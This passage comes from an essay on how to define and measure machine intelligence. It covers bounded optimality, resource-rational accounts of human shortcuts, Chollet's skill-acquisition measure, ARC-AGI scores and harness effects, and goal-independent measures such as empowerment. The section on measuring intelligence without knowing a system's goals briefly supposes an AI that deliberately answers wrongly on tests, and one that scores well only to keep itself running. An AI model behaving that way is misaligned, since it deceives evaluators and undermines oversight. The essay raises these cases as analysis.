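V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every sufficiently high level of complexity n. Here V\* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster or given k times the memory. Roughly, the design is sound if a better machine is all it needs to match any rival. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare methods of sorting a list by how quickly the work grows with the list's length, and ignore whether one method is twice as fast as another.

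The looser standard makes it possible to build a single program that works for any deadline. Using the same three rules, Russell and Subramanian run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No rule finishes within 1 second, the quick rule is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule is best for 8. On a machine four times faster, the combined program has an answer worth 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best program for a random deadline has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds, so the combined program's answer is always at least as good.

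A machine four times as fast is enough in general. Because each deadline is double the one before, the combined program may have to use a program designed for a deadline almost twice as long as the real one, and running the earlier programs first roughly doubles the total time. This helps a designer who can buy a faster machine, but it matters less when comparing two systems on the same machine, where a program that needs four times the speed may lose.

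### Human shortcuts as good use of limited time

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. They begin with a task and an estimate of which computations the human mind can perform and what resources each one takes. From these they work out the best procedure a mind with those limits could use, then check whether people use it. Some apparent mistakes should turn out to be side effects of a good procedure.

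The main test case for resource-rational analysis is anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people who had just seen a random number gave estimates that were too close to it. The usual explanation is that people start from the number and adjust their estimate, but stop too soon. According to resource-rational analysis, they may stop at the right time, because further thinking improves accuracy less and less while taking up more and more time. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the net benefit of thinking therefore reaches a peak and then falls.

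Suppose the right answer is 100, a person starts from an estimate of 20, and each round of thinking halves the remaining error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error in the final estimate and 6 points for each round. The first three rounds save 40, 20 and 10 points, so they are worthwhile, but a fourth would save only 5, so the person should stop at 90. Someone who starts from 180 should stop at 110. Both estimates are biased towards their starting points, even though neither person has made a mistake. If the penalty for each round rises to 15 points, the two should stop at 80 and 120. If instead the penalty for error doubles and the penalty for each round stays at 6 points, they should stop at 95 and 105.

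Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested these predictions in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2017) by separately varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. This is better evidence than the bias alone, because a fixed habit of stopping too soon would not produce both changes.

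The explanation still depends on how people reach their estimates. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people move steadily in one direction away from an anchor. If people don't adjust this way, there may be no adjustment for them to stop at the right time. A mathematical version of the resource-rational theory may still be consistent with this result, because it has a person's estimate move at random and only gradually lose its connection to the anchor.

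*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports an experiment with a different kind of task, in which 99 people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards and could earn a bonus for doing well. Choosing an uncertain option generally took longer than choosing one that promised a high reward. Under time pressure, uncertainty influenced people less and they repeated their earlier choices more often, as we would expect if they were saving time by skipping the slowest reasoning. But they also paid less attention to expected rewards, which almost any theory would predict of people in a hurry.

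Some human errors don't seem to save time or memory. Critics of resource-rational analysis give the example of cult members who became more convinced of their beliefs when the world didn't end on the date they expected. Limited computing power could explain why someone learns too little from evidence, but it is harder to see why it would shift their beliefs in the wrong direction.

### When a simple rule beats an optimising one

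The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues took Simon's work in another direction, which they call ecological rationality. As Lieder and Griffiths describe it, people use simple rules that ignore most of the available information but suit the environments they live in. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information, even when thinking takes no time or effort.

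When data are scarce, a simple rule can be more accurate than a flexible method because both bias and variance contribute to a model's error. A flexible method fits chance patterns in whatever data it receives, so its answers can change a lot from one sample to another. A simple rule's answers vary much less, which can outweigh any bias it has.

The best-known example comes from investment. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared optimised portfolios with portfolios that split the money equally among the assets. For 25 assets, the standard optimising method requires estimates of 25 average returns and 325 figures for how much the returns vary and move together, while an equal split requires no estimates.

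DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data. Each method chose a portfolio using a period of past returns, and the economists recorded how it did in the following month. They then moved the period forward by a month and repeated the test. None of the methods was consistently better than putting an equal share of the money into each asset, whether the measure was return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading. This is probably because an optimiser puts too much money into assets that happened to do well in the period used to choose the portfolio. The economists calculated that, to beat equal shares, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50.

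A defender of optimisation could reply that an ideal investor would know how unreliable the estimates were and would stay close to equal shares. That may be true, but several of the 14 methods included corrections for unreliable estimates and still had no consistent advantage. Equal shares also isn't a good rule everywhere. If a few assets were clearly and permanently better than the rest, even a short record would show it, and an optimiser would do better. The rule's success depends on the environment it is used in, which is why Gigerenzer calls this kind of rationality ecological.

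### Choosing without trusted probabilities

In the portfolio case, 250 years of data would solve the problem, but some problems can't be solved by any amount of similar data. Suppose doctors find out what happened to only 60% of the patients who took a drug, and 70% of those patients recovered. If they know nothing about the rest, the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the others recovered, to 82%, if all of them did. A larger study with the same share of missing patients would leave the same range. A doctor could assign a probability to every rate in that range and then maximise expected utility, but Dominitz and Manski argue that there is often little credible basis for such probabilities. They reject the simplicity weights of universal intelligence for a similar reason.

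The alternatives they discuss are again maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, and minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951 because he found Wald's rule too pessimistic. If w(c, s) is the payoff of action c in state s, then maximin selects the action with the highest value of

min over s of w(c, s)

and minimax regret selects the action with the lowest value of

max over s of [best payoff available in s − w(c, s)]

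The quantity in square brackets is the shortfall, or regret. Maximin and minimax regret gave the same ranking of agents A and B in the three-environment case, but their rankings can differ even in a very small problem.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Maximin selects action 2, which guarantees at least 4. Minimax regret selects action 1, which falls short of the better action by at most 5. This happens in state 2, where action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5. Action 2 can fall short by 6, in state 1. An expected-utility maximiser chooses action 1 if it thinks the probability of state 1 is above 5/11 (about 45%), and action 2 if it thinks the probability is lower.

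Each action is better in one state, so the chooser can't reject either outright. None of the three methods counts as more intelligent than the others, so no single choice is the rational one. A test that marked action 1 as correct would partly measure whether the agent used the same method as the tester.

### Optimisation with constraints, or something broader?

There is a good case that bounded optimality is the rational-agent account with constraints added. It starts with a utility function and looks for the maximum, as before, but only among the programs that a given machine can run. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes a similar approach in which the agent maximises expected utility subject to

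D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ B

Here p₀ is the agent's initial probability of choosing each option and p is its probability after thinking. D measures how far thinking has changed these probabilities, and B is the most change the agent can make. With two options and a 50–50 start, a definite choice requires 1 bit of information, and an 80–20 split requires about 0.28 bits. An agent limited to 0.28 bits can therefore pick the better option at most 80% of the time. If B is large enough, the agent becomes an ordinary maximiser.

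Economists treated satisficing in the same way. In 1961, George Stigler described a buyer who searches for a used car until the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost. Simon had found the mathematical equivalence between satisficing and this kind of search in 1956, and allowed that a chooser who keeps adjusting its aspiration level might, in the long run, do as well as one who optimises with search costs included. But he complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Stigler's buyer has to know the costs and benefits of searching to stop at the right time, whereas Simon's chooser satisfices because it doesn't know them. Including the time and memory that thinking takes makes the problem harder to solve.

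Simon's notion is arguably broader because he asks whether an agent has a sensible way of deciding, given what it knows, and this can be answered without referring to an optimum. Sometimes there may be no optimum. The job seeker with three separate minimums has no single utility function to maximise, and the doctor with missing data has no trusted probabilities for calculating an expectation.

Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis keep the old way of scoring agents and change only which agents are candidates. That change still matters for a definition of intelligence, because many shortcuts then count as signs of good design rather than defects, and because a real system can meet the standard. Satisficing and choice without trusted probabilities depart further from the rational-agent account, since they drop the assumption that every choice has a best answer, but they are somewhat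 less precise. Judging whether a satisficer is intelligent requires judging whether its aspiration level was reasonable, and Simon offered only a rough account of how a chooser should set that level.

Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. A chess program that always makes the first legal move is optimal for a machine that can do nothing else. The theory of bounded optimality therefore makes testable predictions only if researchers establish the limits independently, or change the costs and see whether behaviour changes as predicted, as Lieder and colleagues did.

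### No ranking without a budget

When time and memory are limited, which of two systems does better can depend on how much thinking they can do. Of Russell and Subramanian's three rules, the quick one is best with a deadline of 4 seconds, the medium one with 6 and the slow one with 8. Faster hardware has the same effect as more time. On a machine twice as fast, the slow rule takes 3.5 seconds, so it becomes the best choice for the 4-second deadline.

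The same is true of language models. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces a model's variance but not its bias. Comparing models on one answer each could therefore give a different result from comparing them on 32 each, particularly if one model's errors are mostly variance and another's are mostly bias. Such a result is incomplete unless it includes how much time and computation each system had.

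Dominitz and Manski would object to counting computing power as intelligence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than its owner, but they regard it as a device that people use, not as more intelligent than people. Giving two programs the same machine and the same time partly answers this objection, because any difference in their results then comes from the programs. But the resulting ranking of the programs holds only for that machine and that amount of time.

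Russell and Subramanian prove that if one program's answer is at least as good as another's at every moment, its expected reward is at least as high no matter when the deadline might come. This gives a partial order of programs. The quick rule followed by the medium one ranks at least as high as the quick rule alone, because it has the same answer for the first 7 seconds and a better one afterwards. The quick and medium rules alone can't be ranked this way, because the quick one has the better answer between 2 and 5 seconds and the medium one does from then on.

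## Is intelligence better defined by learning than by performance?

A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to learn. If its designer knows the environment well enough, the best program may be a fixed set of rules. Several researchers would not call such a program intelligent, however well it performs. They think that intelligence is the ability to become good at new things, and that skill is only a result of it.

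### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge when it has to act before it knows everything relevant to its problem, and insufficient resources when it lacks the time or memory to use everything it does know. He later describes intelligence, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, as a system's ability to achieve its goals under these two restrictions by using experience to adapt. A pocket calculator always answers the same question in the same way, whereas people learn most of their solutions, so their answers often change with experience.

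AIXI doesn't meet Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power, whereas a slow and clumsy learner does because it has to work with limited resources. Like Simon, Wang starts from the limits of real decision-makers. Wang still treats intelligence as achieving goals, but doesn't judge success against an ideal agent.

His definition is better at distinguishing intelligent systems from unintelligent ones than at ranking them. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept most of it but suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A surgeon who stopped learning ten years ago, for example, may still be the right person to operate.

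### How developers can buy skill

The AI researcher François Chollet developed the best-known definition of intelligence based on learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he explains why people take skill as a sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so someone who plays well must have learned, and they could probably have learned many other things. We can't draw the same conclusion about a machine. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing but play chess, and building it taught researchers little about human thought.

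Developers can increase a machine's skill by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. When it meets a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data this program could master any video game, but it would still fail in situations unlike those it had stored. Adding data increases its skill without improving its ability to generalise.

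### Skill divided by what it took to acquire

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. For a chosen set of tasks, the score is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the tester places on a task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning the series of situations and feedback the system practises on, and p(C) is the probability that the system goes through it. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to skill level θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task gets a lower score.

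Chollet measures the remaining three quantities against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long.

- Priors (P) are the part of the solution that the system starts with. If it would take another 800 bits to get from the untrained system to the solution, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects this figure.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, added up over every step. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after 10 steps, the next 90 don't count. If a slow learner needs all 100, they all count.
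- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is how far the solution goes beyond what practice required. Take the shortest program that handles every practice situation perfectly. If it would take another 500 bits to turn this program and the untrained system into a solution, GD is 0.5.

One of Chollet's examples shows why the last quantity matters. A program learns to label points on a line from two examples, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The very short rule "true if above 0" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Legg and Hutter reward agents for expecting the simplest pattern, whereas Chollet's formula gives no credit for a task on which the simplest pattern is enough.

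Suppose three systems play a new card game equally well. Each reaches a skill of 0.8 every time it trains, and the task has a value of 1.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.4 |
| System with most of the strategy built in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.1 |

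The fast and slow learners would perform equally well in a tournament, but the fast one scores twice as high because it needed half as much information in total. The slow learner's score might be even lower in practice, because its extra training may have covered more of the situations in the final test, leaving it less generalising to do. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.2, it would score only 0.16.

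Like universal intelligence, these scores are uncomputable and depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and for building tests, and doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

### How far is this from the rational-agent account?

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure already favours fast learners to some extent, because an agent earns less reward while it is still learning how its environment works. But the measure doesn't distinguish learned ability from built-in ability. An agent whose designer built in good policies for many simple environments could score very highly on it and close to zero on Chollet's measure.

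Chollet also rejects the idea of one scale for all possible minds. He points out that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and he thinks a useful measure has to begin with a set of tasks that someone cares about. In practice, he recommends human tasks.

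Even so, his formula is a weighted average of success across tasks, adjusted for the information that success required. He suggests that researchers could search for systems that maximise a computable version of it. So he changes the quantity to be maximised but still defines intelligence as doing well on some measure.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. He tried to hold priors and experience roughly equal across test-takers instead of measuring them directly. The puzzles are supposed to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule changes the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to work out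 the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that these puzzles are a very specific kind of problem, because each has a single correct answer and the solver has to find the simplest rule that fits. The second point is a difficulty for Chollet, whose formula gives no credit when the shortest rule that fits the practice examples also passes the test. Chollet could reply that the rule that seems simplest to a person, who thinks in terms of objects and shapes, may not be the shortest program.

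The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores improved greatly once companies built models that reason before they answer. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

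Developers may also have produced some of this skill by training models on many similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, explains that a model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include it. The foundation believes that, deliberately or not, training had covered so many similar puzzles that models had much less need to adapt.

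The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys, an undo button or a way to select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out how the game works and what counts as winning. Most of the games are private, and the foundation designed them to be unlike the public ones.

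The score for each level depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three can score at most 40%. The foundation calls every game solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels.

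*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the foundation's work, equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency, but action efficiency is only part of what Chollet defined. Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, but it ignores how much a system already knew, and a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

### One model, two scores

The best official score at release was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8% until Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

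The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum.

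OpenAI had found a similar effect before Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved and its history condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these settings, against 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

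These gaps make it harder to say what the test is measuring. A model's parameters don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the game must be in the text and stored reasoning it can still use. In Chollet's formal theory, an intelligent system includes its current state and the rule for updating it. On this view, the learner is the model together with its memory, and the standard harness discards part of the learner after every move. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also take longer to work out the rules.

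But if memory counts as part of the system, it's less clear what to leave out. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the first result presumably reflects what the researchers knew about games of that kind, and Chollet warned about skill that developers supply in this way. The Decoder reports that he now rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers if it reports the settings and the cost.

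This is a sensible line, and the adapter's success on private games suggests that it provides more than hints about particular games. Astra's 62.7% is then the better score for comparing models under the same conditions, while its 99.9% is better evidence of what it can learn with a good memory. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes up the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness.

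We also can't be sure how much of the rise since March comes from better learning. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and wrote itself compact sets of rules for unfamiliar games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learned. But companies developed the newest models after the format became public. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

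### Speed in place of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) agree with Chollet that learning matters most, but they would stop calling any intelligence "general". They argue that human intelligence seems general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can beat him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

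Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time, memory or data, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer if "general" means covering most possible problems, but Hassabis was describing what the brain could learn without those limits.

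Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialists to do best, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each. They therefore think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

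Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence, arguing that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's score ranks weak agents too, so it doesn't require any system to be strong everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn against using human performance as the final standard, since a test that stops at human level can't distinguish two systems that both pass it.

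Speed is easier to measure than Chollet's ratio, but it brings back the problem he was trying to solve, because a system that already knows most of a task will learn the rest quickly. Faster hardware also shortens training without improving the learning method. Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify what makes a task useful, so two testers could use the same definition and rank systems differently. Their definition departs less from the rational-agent account than Chollet's does, because a system still has to perform well on valuable tasks while minimising the time it takes to reach that performance.

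### Prediction and its benefits

Chen found that definitions based on prediction explained the most and were practical to test, but they can't adequately explain how predictions lead to action or benefit. A forecaster might predict every storm correctly without ever using the predictions to stay dry. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with gainability, the ability to benefit from those predictions.

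Chen's definition is very close to the rational-agent account, since an expected-utility maximiser also has to predict what will happen and then choose well. The definition mainly adds a reason to report the two abilities separately. If two trading programs make the same profit, one may forecast prices well and trade badly while the other does the reverse, and they would need different improvements. But to rank them, we would have to decide how much weight to give forecasting relative to trading, and the definition provides no way to do that.

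### Three levels of intelligence

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, thinks that many definitions disagree because they describe different things. He arranges them in three levels, each of which includes the one before:

- Immediate intelligence is choosing the best actions here and now, given what an agent senses, remembers and wants.
- Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout life.
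- Full-spectrum intelligence adds much of what we find in people, including self-awareness, language, collaboration, feelings and purposes.

Immediate intelligence is the rational-agent account applied to a single moment. Rosenbloom allows that cumulative intelligence could count as rationality over a longer period, because learning now leads to better decisions later. On that reading, a rational agent learns when it expects to benefit, and no new standard is necessary. He also notes that most machine learning only approximates cumulative intelligence, because the learning is finished before the system is put to use.

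Full-spectrum intelligence goes beyond the rational-agent account. Rosenbloom defines a purpose, for example, as an aim that "truly matters" to the agent, and an agent can choose well without having one. This level is closer to the everyday meaning of "intelligence" but less exact by Carnap's test. Rosenbloom admits that his list is somewhat ad hoc and that it is still unclear how feelings might apply to machines.

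### What a system can do now, and next month

A safety researcher could object to all the learning-based definitions that danger depends on what a system can do now. A model that can already help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous whether it learned this from ten examples or ten billion. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes a language model with permanently fixed parameters and deterministic output. It can't learn, but Ng considers it intelligent in any field where it reliably solves problems. He separates synchronic capability, which is what a system can do at a given time, from diachronic capability, which is its ability to become competent at new things.

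The ARC-AGI-3 results support the objection. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI. Anyone who judged it by how efficiently it learned new games would have badly underestimated what it could do.

Defenders of learning-based definitions can reply that measurements of current skill go out of date, and that learning speed helps predict future skill. Suppose one system scores 60 on a test of some dangerous skill and improves by 2 points a month, while another scores 40 and improves by 10. The second will catch up in two and a half months and then pull ahead, but a researcher who had measured only their current skill would have focused on the first.

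This reply is correct if the rates last and both systems get the experience they need. A fast learner that never gets to practise a dangerous skill may stay bad at it. Many of today's models also learn little that lasts after training, so what the next version can do depends mainly on how its developers train it. To predict that, we would need to measure how efficiently the developers' whole training process turns data into skill. Learning within a single task is a more immediate concern, because it can improve without any new training. For example, after OpenAI changed two settings, a model that had been stuck on the first level of a game went on to finish it.

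## Can intelligence be measured without saying what a system wants?

Chollet's formula and the Legg–Hutter score both count success at tasks the system did not choose, so they work only if the system is trying to succeed at those tasks. Suppose two machines have the same design, but one is built to make as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples. If a tester rewards them for staples, the paperclip maximiser scores zero, even if it is capable enough to have built factories across a continent, and a clumsy machine that makes a dozen staples a day scores higher.

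This mistake is serious for safety researchers because the machine they most need to detect is a very capable one with a goal nobody intended. Ordinary exams have the same weakness, since a system that knows the answers and deliberately gives wrong ones gets the same mark as one that knows nothing. A machine with an unintended goal might still collect the reward if a good score helped keep it running, but then its score would depend on whether it gained anything by looking capable.

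Scoring each system by its own goal would not distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a rock would get a perfect score. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of intelligence that appear whatever the goal is, or that require knowing less about it.

### Means that serve almost any end

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need energy, materials and computing power. They would behave in much the same way for a long time, perhaps until both were drawing nuclear energy from stars, before one filled the universe with paperclips and the other with staples. An online discussion of this example led to the rough definition that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, the intermediate aims that help with most final ones. The words "tends to" mean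 that an agent with a good strategy can still count as intelligent if it is unlucky.

This approach reverses the usual order of decision theory, which starts with a utility function and works out the behaviour. We first measure how effective an agent is, then compare equally effective agents to see how else they differ. This suits an animal like a mouse, whose brain may contain no final goals, only learned estimates of how good each situation is. These estimates depend on one another. If the left branch of a path leads to food worth 3 to the mouse and the right branch to food worth 5, the fork should be worth 5, because the mouse can choose the right branch. If we could change only the fork's value in the mouse's brain to 1, the mouse might avoid the fork and never get the food, so changing one of its motives would have made it less intelligent.

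Under this definition, some goals make an agent count as less intelligent. A very impatient agent scores badly because it neglects to build up energy. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible scores even worse, however cleverly it evades its rescuers. One could accept these as exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom already allowed a few. It is harder to accept that a machine that does one modest job brilliantly and then stops also gets a low score.

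Critics added that the definition doesn't fit tasks that end after a single move, such as answering a question in mathematics, where there is nothing to acquire. The proposer replied that the dangerous activities, such as inventing new technology, take many steps. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to assess danger, but it means the definition measures only one kind of intelligent behaviour. Tarsney's proof also limits the definition, since ranking options by power often requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

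Another suggestion from the same discussion is to count how many goals a system could reach if it had them. The paperclip maximiser would then count as intelligent because its planning would work equally well for staples. Testing this would require removing the goal and leaving the rest of the machine intact, which may be impossible if the two are mixed together. A prompt does something like this for a language model, but only if the model adopts the goal in the prompt.

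### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a measure that works with any goal, provided the tester knows what it is. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he asks how unlikely it is that a random selection would do as well. Almost no random text is a play as good as one of Shakespeare's, so writing one takes a great deal of what he calls optimisation power:

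optimisation power = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good / number of possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, so the score is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so a score of 10 bits means that only 1 outcome in 1,024 is.

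The formula needs only a preference order, which ranks outcomes from best to worst without saying how much better one is than another. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends this as a foundation for AI safety because a definition with fewer parts is easier to reason about, and theorems proved from it should apply to many systems. The order can also be the machine's own, so the paperclip maximiser gets credit for making paperclips.

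But the score can depend heavily on how we rank the outcomes. Suppose an auction gives five of ten people a ticket each, which it can do in 252 ways. If we rank these by how much the winners were willing to pay, the auction's result is the best one and scores about 8 bits. If we rank them by who needs a ticket most, half of the 252 might be at least as good as the auction's result, which would then score 1 bit.

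The formula also ignores how the system reached its result. Water that runs to the bottom of a valley scores highly if lower places rank higher. A participant in the discussion of *measuring optimization power* argued that once a program can play provably correct checkers, the game seems to need no more optimisation power than water needs to run downhill, although most people still find it hard. The participant concluded that measuring how impressive a feat is would take something more complex. The formula also leaves out time and memory, so a program that tries every possibility scores as highly as one that finds the answer at once.

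### Control over the future

Empowerment does without a preference order. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions.

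A woman in a hall with four unlocked doors can choose to be in any of four rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, trying either of them leaves her in the hall. Her actions then have three possible results, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a guard instead pushes her through one of the four doors at random, her empowerment is zero, because she could still end up in any of the rooms but her actions don't affect which one.

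Because the formula takes a maximum, it describes the agent's situation and not how well the agent uses it. A fool in the hall has 2 bits of empowerment, more than a genius in a locked cell, who has almost none. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a version called effective empowerment, which depends on the agent's behaviour. It is the average information between an agent's actions and later states of its environment, taken over the states that the agent encounters. The score applies to the whole system, which is a language model together with its prompt, including any stored memories.

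If rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, an agent with more control over the future can expect more reward, so empowerment is a reasonable stand-in for ability when a tester doesn't know what the agent wants. But few real goals spread rewards so evenly. Effective empowerment can also give good judgement a low score when it is measured one action at a time. An agent that always takes the same excellent action in a given state conveys no information, while one that picks among the four doors at random conveys 2 bits.

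Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer published a related idea in 2013, which they called causal entropic forces. A system at position x experiences a push

F = T ∇S(x, τ)

where S is the entropy of all the paths that the system could follow over the next period τ, ∇S points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. If 64 equally likely paths lie open from a spot on the left and 4 from a spot on the right, their entropies are 6 bits and 2 bits, so the push is to the left. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced, because more futures are open from that position. Nobody had given the cart balancing as a goal.

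The result is elegant, but intelligent behaviour often closes off options. A surgeon who has made the first cut and a company that has signed a contract have both given up many possible futures to get one they prefer. Path entropy also includes futures that chance would bring about, such as the many paths a leaf could take on a windy roof, even though the leaf can't control which one it takes.

### Many answers from a short description

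Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, looks for intelligence in the relation between what a system can produce and how long its description is:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

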